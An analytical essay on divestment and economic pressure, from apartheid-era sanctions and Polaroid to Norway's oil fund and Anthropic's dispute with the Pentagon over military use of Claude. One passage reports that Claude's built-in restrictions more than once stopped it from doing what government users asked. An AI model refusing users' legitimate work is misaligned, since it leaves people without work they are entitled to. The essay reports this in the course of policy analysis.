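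Companies made large claims for the code. An Exxon spokesperson told Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of big business, that a great deal had been achieved, citing the organisation of black unions and the repeal of the ban on mixed marriages. The historian Mattie Webb (2020), however, argues in *Beyond Desegregation* that reforms of trade union law removed some racial provisions but served business and foreign investors more than workers. Parliament did not repeal the laws on land, residential segregation and racial classification until June 1991.

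The code may well have improved conditions in the signatories' own workplaces, but compliance ratings alone don't show whether it did. Measuring its effect would require comparing those workplaces with similar ones whose owners had not signed. Critics also told Multinational Monitor that the code made the companies' presence look legitimate and gave them an excuse to stay.

In May 1985 Sullivan announced that he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended within two years. He did so in 1987, and also asked President Reagan to impose an embargo and break off diplomatic relations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, a council of 104 chief executives from signatory companies regretted the call and said their companies would go on following the principles. The Reagan administration also thought they should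 stay. Sullivan had set a clear deadline and kept to it, but he had no power over the government and could only withdraw his endorsement from the companies.

His change of mind is significant evidence because he had good reason to defend his own code. But he judged it by whether it had ended apartheid, which is a far harder test than whether it had improved working conditions.

Leaving hurt workers too. The economists Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer found that the companies that left were those with the best records on social responsibility, according to a summary by AIER, a free-market think tank. South African buyers got the businesses cheaply. The economist Thomas Hazlett, quoted in Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?*, estimated their gains at $5 billion to $10 billion between 1984 and 1989.

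### Polaroid tries to bar one customer

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras and film, tried to stay in South Africa while refusing to supply its government. In 1970 two of its employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the government was using Polaroid products for passbook photographs. Black South Africans had to carry these documents, which controlled where they could live and work. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and demanded that the company leave the country.

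That October, Polaroid said it would halt sales that might directly or indirectly help the apartheid programme, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). It also set up a committee of 14 employees to consider what to do next. Two black and two white members visited South Africa and unanimously recommended that Polaroid keep doing business there, but not with the government.

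In 1971, Polaroid announced the result in full-page newspaper advertisements, which Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* reproduces in part. Its distributor would stop selling to the government, raise the pay of its non-white employees and train them for important jobs, and Polaroid would spend some of its South African profits on education for black people. The ban on government sales covered the army and police, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. Polaroid also fired Hunter and Williams.

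An article in Physics Today defended Polaroid's decision to stay in South Africa. It argued that the government could have got Polaroid film even if the company had left, because shops all over the world sold it. The article conceded that staying "might well produce no changes at all".

Polaroid was also only one of several suppliers. The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* reports that, by the company's own figures, its equipment took about 20% of passbook pictures in 1970. If Polaroid had cut off the government completely and nobody had replaced its products, the passbook programme would have lost a fifth of its pictures. The real loss would have been much smaller, because film was easy to buy and other cameras could do the work.

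Polaroid also depended on its independent South African distributor, Frank and Hirsch, to enforce the ban, though the distributor stood to earn money from any sale to the government. Company memos quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, an article in an activist magazine, showed that Polaroid's identification systems had already reached the army and air force through the distributor.

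In 1977 Robert Lenzner, a reporter for the Boston Globe, revealed that Frank and Hirsch was selling film to the government for passbooks, even though Polaroid had barred such sales more than six years earlier. Polaroid's managers denied having known. On 21 November the company cut its business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*.

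Polaroid's departure did not end the passbook system, which lasted until 1986. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the dispute, calls Polaroid's attempt at engagement futile but argues that it made other American companies question their presence in South Africa. It also credits the dispute with inspiring Sullivan's code and the student divestment movement.

### The banks stop lending

South Africa was much more exposed to its lenders than to Polaroid. Coulibaly reports that by 1985 the country's foreign liabilities had reached nearly 70% of GDP. Loans made up more than 60% of these liabilities, and 70% of the loans were due within a year. Multiplying these figures gives short-term loans worth roughly 29% of GDP. A borrower in this position depends on lenders repeatedly renewing its loans, so they can cause a crisis by refusing.

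Protests and riots had spread since September 1984, when a new constitution gave separate chambers of parliament to Indian and mixed-race South Africans but still excluded black people. The government declared a state of emergency in July 1985. Soon afterwards, news broke that Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, would stop lending to South African businesses. The rand fell 11.5% within a few hours, according to The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985). Teoh and colleagues had found little effect from announcements by shareholders and legislators, but Chase was refusing new money to a borrower that badly needed it.

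Other banks pulled back. On 1 September the government suspended most repayments of capital for four months but kept paying interest. It did not have the $12 billion it needed for short-term debts due over the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments*. The standstill covered $14 billion of debt owed to banks. Several banks refused for political reasons to negotiate directly with South Africa, so Fritz Leutwiler, a former president of the Swiss National Bank, mediated, according to Stellenbosch University.

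The refusal had such a large effect because many lenders withdrew within weeks and South Africa had no other comparable source of money. Coal companies, by contrast, lost their banks gradually, and some found partial replacements.

It is less clear that the banks were trying to change anything. A bank that expected a revolution or a default would have wanted its money back whatever it thought of apartheid. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), Bank of Boston, Bankers Trust, Mellon and Wells Fargo had said by 1986 that they would make no loans until apartheid ended, but Citibank had not ruled out new lending, and neither had Chase, which had set off the panic.

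South Africans themselves had done much to make lending look risky. On the day the government announced the standstill, 77,500 black miners went on strike at seven coal and gold mines. It therefore makes little sense to treat the bank withdrawal as foreign pressure separate from domestic resistance.

### Sanctions become law

In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. Among other measures, it banned imports of South African iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products, along with most goods made by state-owned companies.

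Evenett estimated how much such laws reduced trade. He compared eight industrialised countries' imports from South Africa with their imports from 30 other middle-income countries between 1978 and 1999, adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. The American law had the largest effect, cutting US imports from South Africa by a third. Those imports had not recovered by 1999, eight years after the United States lifted its sanctions. Evenett concludes that a promise to lift sanctions may be a weaker incentive than people had thought, because trade may not recover.

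American companies also left. Of the 350 to 400 with direct investments in South Africa in January 1984, only 136 reportedly remained by mid-1988. From January 1985 to June 1989, about $10.8 billion flowed out of the country in loan repayments and other capital. Coulibaly calculates that average growth in output per worker fell from 2.2% a year in the eight years before 1985 to 0.8% between 1985 and 1993. Over the later period, output per worker averaged 9.5% less than if the earlier growth had continued.

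The full 9.5% should not be attributed to sanctions and lost finance alone. The figure assumes that the earlier growth would otherwise have continued through years of unrest, and Coulibaly acknowledges that instability, domestic policy and the world economy could have contributed. *Policy change and economic growth*, a South African policy paper, cites sanctions, political instability and the government's own economic decisions as joint causes.

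Hazlett doubts that trade sanctions did even that much. He points out that South Africa's total trade did not fall below its previous level, and that growth sped up after the American and European measures of autumn 1986. His evidence is compatible with Evenett's result if exporters found other buyers for the goods Americans stopped buying, and with Coulibaly's because growth can improve on a bad year and still fall short of its earlier average. But it counts against the idea that the 1986 law crippled the economy.

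### Why did the government give way?

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader Nelson Mandela. Parliament repealed the central apartheid laws the following year, and Mandela became president in 1994.

Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that economic sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid. They did limited economic damage, and years passed between the sanctions and the political change. He gives more weight to the collapse of the communist bloc. The ANC had Soviet support and communist allies, and white leaders had long feared that majority rule would bring a communist government. When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989, negotiation looked less dangerous to them. Hazlett makes much the same argument.

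The end of the Cold War helps explain why the government moved in 1990 and not in 1986. It does less to explain why the government had to move at all, since a government whose enemy has just lost its main backer might also decide to hold on. Strikes and township revolts had made the country hard to govern, and the loss of foreign loans made it harder to finance growth. Levy accepts that one cannot rule out an effect from sanctions, since they came before the change, and he thinks their main effect was probably psychological.

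Even committed campaigners made fairly modest claims for sanctions. Jennifer Davis, who had worked for them since 1966, wrote in an article on South African History Online that she could not call sanctions "either swift or overwhelmingly effective", though she believed they had played an important role. The AAM Archives' *Apartheid is bankrupt* (1989), from the records of the British Anti-Apartheid Movement, links the 1985 debt crisis more directly to the negotiations of the early 1990s, but many other causes could have contributed in the nearly five years between them.

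On this evidence, resistance inside South Africa seems to have mattered most, and the end of the Cold War probably helped determine the timing. Among the foreign economic pressures, the loss of bank lending seems most likely to have hurt the government. The trade laws had a smaller effect, and share sales had almost no direct effect. However, nobody has measured these contributions against each other, and the banks left partly because of the resistance.

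### Did divestment work through stigma?

Supporters of divestment often reply that its point is to make a company or government disreputable, not to have a financial effect. Legislators then find it easier to act. South Africa is their best example. A protest by Polaroid workers helped inspire student campaigns, states and cities changed how they invested, and Congress eventually passed a law that measurably reduced trade.

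The order of events fits the claim but does not prove it. The violence in South Africa from 1984 might have led Congress to impose sanctions even without a divestment campaign, and we have no similar country without such a campaign for comparison. Kaempfer and Lowenberg offer another explanation in *Sanctioning South Africa*, that sanctions reflect the interests of groups inside the countries that impose them. An American steelmaker, for instance, gains from a ban on South African steel whether or not the ban weakens apartheid. This would explain why governments adopt sanctions that do little damage to their target.

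The later campaign against fossil fuels gives some support to the first step in the argument, that divestment brings publicity. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo linked divestment announcements to extra media scrutiny, but that link does not show that the publicity led to new laws. In Texas, the state acted against the boycotters instead.

The South African campaign was politically easier than campaigns against oil and gas companies in one respect, because few American politicians in 1986 defended apartheid itself. Even Reagan's administration argued mainly about how best to end it. Many voters and legislators support oil and gas companies, so drawing attention to them can mobilise their defenders as well as their critics.

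## What has happened when investors pressed technology companies about military customers?

Polaroid's managers said they had not known that their distributor was selling film for passbooks. Companies that sell cloud computing and AI have a similar problem on a larger scale, because armies buy much the same services as shops and hospitals. Some shareholders have asked these companies how they check what military customers do with their products. Norway's government suspended the ethical rules of its sovereign wealth fund because it feared the fund would have to sell its shares in these companies.

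### Asking Alphabet for a report

A shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked the board to commission an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms in conflict zones. It didn't ask Alphabet to drop any customer. The proposal won 4.50% of the vote, according to *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, its entry in the PRI's database of shareholder proposals. Before the vote, the Italian asset manager Anima said it would vote in favour because the report could reveal gaps in Alphabet's policies, while the Spanish asset manager Kutxabank Gestión said it would vote against.

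The low vote may have kept the subject off later ballots. An American company can leave out a shareholder proposal if a similar one recently won too little support, which after a first vote means less than 5%. Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, and none was about military customers. The closest, which won 6.01% of the vote, asked for a report on gaps in how Alphabet handles the data of its users and cloud customers.

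### Founders with ten votes a share

These percentages understate support among outside shareholders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and do not trade on the stock market. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a financial data vendor's online analysis of the company's filings, puts Class B at 6.9% of Alphabet's shares and 58.9% of its votes. Page and Brin together control 52.7% of the votes, so no proposal can pass if they both oppose it.

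Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for each class of share, but one can estimate the outside vote by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. About 744 million votes supported the proposal on customer data, out of 12,370 million cast, which gives the official 6.0%. Class B accounts for 8,358 million votes. Without them, 4,013 million are left, and 744 million is 18.5% of that. The same method gives these results for other proposals in 2026:

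| Proposal at Alphabet | Official support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| More disclosure on climate goals | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Report on handling of user and customer data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

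The adjustment roughly triples every figure. If turnout and the founders' holdings were similar when shareholders voted on the conflict-zone proposal, the 4.50% support it received would be about 14% of the outside vote. The adjusted figures are the highest consistent with the official results, because outside support would be lower if some Class B holders had voted in favour or had not voted.

The estimates seem about right, though. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that a climate proposal similar to the one at Alphabet won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, which has no ten-vote shares. That is fairly close to the 22.6% estimated for Alphabet's outside shareholders.

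Founder control therefore explains why the conflict-zone proposal could not win, but not why so few outside shareholders voted for it. Even on the generous estimate, only about one in seven outside votes supported it. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board on AI unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

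Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve from its ballot, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, agreed in five cases. Investors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing most such requests. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none went to a vote.

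There is little sign that the votes changed what companies do. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits only one proposal with any influence, the request that the audit committee oversee AI. Alphabet had set up a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025 and pointed to it when opposing the proposal. But a company can set up a risk committee for many reasons, and this one did not commit Alphabet to anything about its military customers. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 after newspaper reports about the unit's use of its services, not after losing a vote.

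### Norway sells its Caterpillar shares

An investor that cannot win a shareholder vote can still sell its shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is worth about $2.1 trillion and has published its ethical rules for two decades, has dropped large American companies before. It excluded Walmart over labour and human rights, then bought its shares again in 2019. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) credits a long engagement with reforms at Walmart, though the sequence of events alone can't show that the fund caused them.

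In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that Norway's oil fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. On 25 August, after an urgent review, the fund announced that it was divesting from five Israeli companies and from Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers had demolished houses in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). The US State Department objected to the Caterpillar decision.

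On 4 November the Norwegian parliament suspended the system for excluding companies from the country's oil fund on ethical grounds. Under that system, the fund's Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the central bank, Norges Bank, which manages the fund, made the final decision. Parliament told the council to stop making recommendations and the bank to stop acting on the old rules until new ones were ready. According to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, the governing Labour Party presented the plan on the day of the vote, without the usual committee stage. One member of the council, Cecilie Hellestveit, resigned.

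Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, explained why in Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). He feared that the case against Caterpillar would become a "template" for technology companies and force the fund to sell technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, about 11% of the fund. A United Nations special rapporteur had reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave the Israeli government wide access to their cloud and AI technology. The council had several technology companies under investigation, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

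A sale on that scale was far from certain, because the council had not finished its investigations and Norges Bank could have rejected its advice. But Stoltenberg's reasoning was plausible. Norges Bank had dropped a bulldozer maker because of what a customer did with the bulldozers. If the council had found that Israel's military was using a company's cloud services for similar abuses, the bank would have struggled to explain why it was keeping the shares. A published exclusion rule makes a threat to sell more believable because it applies to every company, but that also meant the government could not easily limit this rule to companies the fund could do without.

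### Who would have paid for the sale?

If the fund had replaced all $230 billion of its technology shares with other shares, and the replacements had returned five percentage points less over a year, Norway would have missed out on $11.5 billion. It would have gained as much if they had returned five points more, but a fund meant to follow the whole market has no reason to make that bet. The Norwegian government expects transfers from the fund to pay for about 27% of its 2026 budget.

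The technology companies had much less at stake. Estimates from research on share prices suggest that losing one large shareholder would have raised their cost of capital by a fraction of a percentage point at most. They also have little need for new shareholders. In 2025 Alphabet earned $132 billion and spent $46 billion buying back its own shares.

Norway also had to consider how the US government would respond. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. Schjerva (2026), a director at a public affairs firm, points out in the opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?") that a threat of tariffs or restricted market access can work without being carried out, as long as Norges Bank believes it.

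The pause has defenders beyond the finance ministry. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party argues that the fund exists to secure the welfare of future generations and should not be a tool of foreign policy. Parliament also has a reasonable claim to decide whether a national pension fund should give up a tenth of its portfolio. Critics mainly object that the pause protects companies because of their size. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* quotes Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, as saying that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

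### What would replace the old rules?

A commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026. Under the proposals, Norges Bank would generally try engagement first and exclude a company only if that failed, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the commission's members works. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The commission also wants to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and most of the public argument has been about this proposal.

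Other proposals matter more for technology companies. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. Norges Bank would have to consider whether an exclusion left the fund broad and diversified, and how the company's home country might react. Schjerva calls the result "too big to exclude" and notes that the commission sets no size threshold.

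According to Schjerva, the commission would also normally rule out excluding a company that sells generic products that a customer then uses for serious abuses. Polaroid film would have qualified as generic, and bulldozers and ordinary cloud storage probably would too. An AI model is harder to classify. A developer that sells an army the same chatbot it sells to everyone could call it generic, but one that adapts a model for choosing targets would have trouble making that claim.

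Heeb and Kölbel's letters to 300 companies tested something close to engagement backed by the possibility of exclusion. The commission's plan might work similarly on a company of ordinary size, but the threat of exclusion would be weak for the largest companies. If Norges Bank must weigh the loss of diversification and the anger of the US government, managers at Microsoft or Alphabet can reasonably expect it to keep the shares even if they refuse its requests.

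Under the new plan, the council's advice would also no longer become public, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, Tollersrud's (2026) analysis for the broadcaster NRK. Norges Bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons, but outsiders would have no way of knowing when the council had found a serious risk and the bank had kept the shares anyway. A very large company would be most likely to benefit from its size in those cases.

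The pause had not ended by mid-October 2026. The proposals must go through a public consultation before the government decides what to put forward (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Norway's trade union confederation expected the new framework to apply from 2027 (LO, 2026).

### Pension funds and military AI

Other pension funds own parts of AI companies that they didn't choose individually. At least 182 public and private pension funds have invested in companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?* The research group Empower did the analysis with the centre, Open MIC and the Heartland Initiative. These groups want pension funds to take the human rights risks of military AI more seriously, so they have an interest in showing that many funds are exposed.

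The researchers first listed 32 companies, most of them private, that had developed, marketed or otherwise positioned generative AI for military or national security use. Anthropic, OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril are included because of contracts or agreements with the US Department of Defense. Other companies have much weaker links. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, is included because one of its senior advisers joined the US Army Reserve. The researchers then used Preqin, a commercial database of private investments, to count the funding rounds in which each investor had probably taken part.

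This method can show that pension money reaches these companies, but not how much. A fund with a few thousand dollars in one company counts the same as a fund with a hundred million. The 182 also includes any fund whose only link is to a company with a weak military connection. The figure suggests that exposure is common, but it can't support a claim that pension funds are an important source of money for military AI.

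Many pension funds invest in young companies through venture capital firms, which choose the companies and deal with their managers. A teacher in such a fund who objects to an AI developer's military contract would have to persuade the fund, which would have to persuade the venture capital firm, which would have to persuade the developer. Either the fund or the firm can decide the matter is not worth raising.

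### Who can press an AI developer?

Venture capital firms have more influence over a private AI developer than the pension funds that invest through them, because they supply new finance and can negotiate conditions before they invest. Few seem to use this influence to address human rights. The Business and Human Rights Centre surveyed ten large venture capital funds and two start-up accelerators that invest heavily in generative AI, including Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund. Only one of the twelve states that it checks for human rights problems before investing.

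The largest technology companies also invest in AI developers. Microsoft has a significant stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have large minority stakes in Anthropic. Some also provide the computing power that developers need to train and run their models. A large cloud provider would be harder to replace than an ordinary shareholder, for the same reason that coal companies had trouble replacing their banks.

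But these partners are unlikely to use that power to discourage military sales. Amazon's cloud business worked with Anthropic and the software company Palantir to bring Claude to the Department of Defense, so Amazon profits from the kind of sale other investors might object to. Google and Microsoft also want governments as cloud customers. Such investors might well press a developer to accept a military contract.

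Anthropic may soon have public shareholders as well, since in 2026 it filed the documents needed to sell its shares to the public. Investors could refuse to buy the new shares, but this would have little effect if others wanted them. Those who do buy may be able to file proposals like the one at Alphabet, though the chances of a proposal passing will depend on how Anthropic divides the votes.

Public shareholders might not want restrictions on military use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put its government business at risk, and a shareholder interested only in returns could ask the company to give way. Exxon's investors supported Engine No. 1 because its case was partly about money. Investors who want an AI developer to refuse military work would have to find enough shareholders who will accept lower profits, or show that refusing is good for the business, perhaps because it helps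 the company recruit engineers.

### When the investor needs the company

A fund that tries to own the whole market can drop a small company with almost no effect, but it can't drop a very large one and still track the market. Norway's fund could sell Caterpillar and remain an index fund, but not if it sold a tenth of its portfolio. Its finance minister said so publicly, which also told the companies concerned. The investors with enough shares to worry a technology company are therefore often the ones that would find it hardest to sell them.

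Voting is much cheaper than selling for such a fund, since it can oppose Alphabet's board every year and keep all its shares. The founders can outvote it at Alphabet and Meta, but not at Amazon or Microsoft, where large investors could in principle win, and in Broccardo and colleagues' model they would. But the Norwegian parliament has told its fund to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. A manager with those instructions can support a report on military customers if it might reveal a business risk, but would find it much harder to vote to give up a profitable contract because it harms other people.

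## How far is an AI supplier like a shareholder?

A shareholder who objects to a company's military customers has to persuade its managers to act. An AI developer can decide for itself whether to sell its models to a military and on what terms. But the developer is dealing with a government, which can respond in more ways than a company can. The table compares the two and includes a bank, which is in some ways more like the developer than a shareholder is.

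| | Shareholder in a large listed company | Bank asked for a new loan | AI developer supplying a military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaving removes | Nothing the company uses | Money the company planned to spend | A tool the military uses, and later versions of it |
| Who fills the gap | The buyer of the shares, at once | Another lender, if one is willing | A rival developer or a freely downloadable model, after a delay |
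| What rights staying gives | Votes and shareholder proposals | Loan terms, and a new decision at each renewal | Contract terms, technical controls and a chance to give advice, but no vote |
| What the stayer can see | Published accounts and whatever managers disclose | The borrower's finances, often in detail | Very little once the model runs on classified systems |
| What the other side can do in return | Ignore the shareholder or, rarely, sue | Take its business elsewhere | Cancel contracts, stop contractors using the product, threaten to compel supply |

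### What does the customer lose?

Selling shares takes nothing away from the company, but a military that loses an AI model loses a tool its staff use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, records that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, and their trade associations told the court that members would need to re-engineer these products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

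Withholding AI is therefore more like refusing new finance than selling shares. As with a bank's refusal, the effect depends on how much the refusing firms supply, whether they really withdraw, how easily the customer can replace them, and how much it needs outside suppliers.

When an AI company stops supplying a military, the military can be left with the model it already has, much as a borrower refused a new loan still has the old one. The district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Nor can anyone update such a model like ordinary software, because a newly trained model has to replace it. If Anthropic stops supplying the Pentagon, the Pentagon loses its right to use the current model and its access to better ones, but the current model still works. The loss grows as that model falls behind newer ones.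 A developer that runs the service on its own computers has more immediate power, as Microsoft had when it cut off an Israeli military unit.

### Contract terms, technical controls and advice

A developer that keeps supplying a military can negotiate use restrictions (contract terms or technical controls that bar certain uses), but it can't vote on what the military does.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The district court called such limits purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see the prompts that Pentagon staff typed. The version of Claude for national security users gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government failed for more than six years before a reporter found out.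 Those violations involved boxes of film in a distributor's warehouse, whereas a developer may never learn how its model is used on a classified network.

Technical controls are harder to ignore. Before delivering a model, a developer can train it to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals apply whatever the contract allows. But these controls also give the customer a reason to distrust the product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

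A month earlier, the district court had been much less worried. The incident the government kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The two courts were applying different laws, but together they describe an awkward choice for a developer, which can either rely on a contractual limit and trust the customer to respect it, or build the limit into the model and look like a supplier that might fail in an emergency.

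A developer's clearest advantage over a shareholder is in giving advice, since a shareholder rarely knows more about a product than the managers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on the company's own training and testing when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* that this argument would allow the same use once the technology improves. That is a weakness if the use is wrong in principle, but it may help in a negotiation, because a military gives up less by accepting a limit that could later lapse.

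### What can a government do in return?

A company has few ways to punish a shareholder. ExxonMobil sued two of its investors, but it could not have stopped its suppliers from doing business with them. Governments sometimes punish investors, as Texas did when it listed BlackRock as a boycotter of energy companies. An AI developer is more vulnerable to punishment because the government is also its customer, and its other customers may depend on government contracts.

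The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency head bar contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that use it. The agency head must determine in writing that this is necessary to reduce a risk of sabotage or manipulation, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used this law and an older one against Anthropic. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days earlier, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

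The penalty could have been far larger than the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company feared that the measures, if fully applied, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum value of $100 million a year. Anthropic made this estimate in a lawsuit in which a large loss helped its case. A preliminary injunction soon limited the damage.

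The courts have since allowed part of the penalty. In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with the company. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

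Government lawyers also described a narrower ban in court than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, they said the designation under the older law left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The lasting penalty may therefore be much smaller than the one announced. But a developer has to decide whether to refuse before any court has ruled, and it may lose customers in the meantime. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures.

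### A bargaining example

Some arithmetic helps to show when a military would accept a restriction. This is an illustration with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. If a developer refuses to supply a military without the restriction, and the military lets it go, the military loses

cost of refusal = g × m + s

Here g is the value the military loses each month by using a worse model, m is the number of months until a rival catches up with the model it lost, and s is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose g is 10, m is 4 and s is 60. The total cost of changing suppliers is then 10 × 4 + 60, or 100. If the military values freedom from the restriction at 150, it will reject the restriction and change suppliers.

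Now suppose most developers insist on the same restriction. If the military refuses it, it has to use a much worse model, so g rises to 25, and that model takes a year to catch up. Refusing then costs 25 × 12 + 60, or 360. Accepting the restriction costs 150, so the military accepts it.

The lone developer could also have succeeded if its rivals had been further behind. With g at 10 and s at 60, the military would accept the restriction if m were more than nine months.

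### How far behind are the alternatives?

If one developer refuses, the military can turn to that developer's rivals, which may not be behind. In spring 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, published scores on an index that combines many tests of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 156.18, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 156.13. By this measure m was zero, so only the switching cost of 60 remains in the example.

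Security clearance may matter more than capability. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted before it could support top secret projects. If every rival had to start from the beginning, m would be 18 and the cost of losing the lone developer would be 240, enough to make the military accept the restriction. But the Pentagon had a head start, because Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed to supply its model for classified work before Anthropic's deadline passed, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

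If all the leading developers refused, a military could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The military would not have to send data to the developer, and the developer could not withdraw the models. A joint refusal would therefore have more effect the further open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI's estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The lag was longer for some abilities, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in September on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that involved assembling IKEA furniture.

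Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions they can find online.

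The next table applies these estimates to the example of a joint refusal, with g = 25 and s = 60. The military accepts the restriction if it would lose more than 150 by refusing it.

| Estimate of the lag | Months (m) | Cost to the military | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average in October 2025 | 3 | 135 | Rejected |
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 | 160 | Accepted |
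| AISI, cyber tests in 2026 | 4–7 | 160–235 | Accepted |
| AISI, cyber tests through most of 2025 | 6–10 | 210–310 | Accepted |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | 6–7 | 210–235 | Accepted |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 | 260–310 | Accepted |

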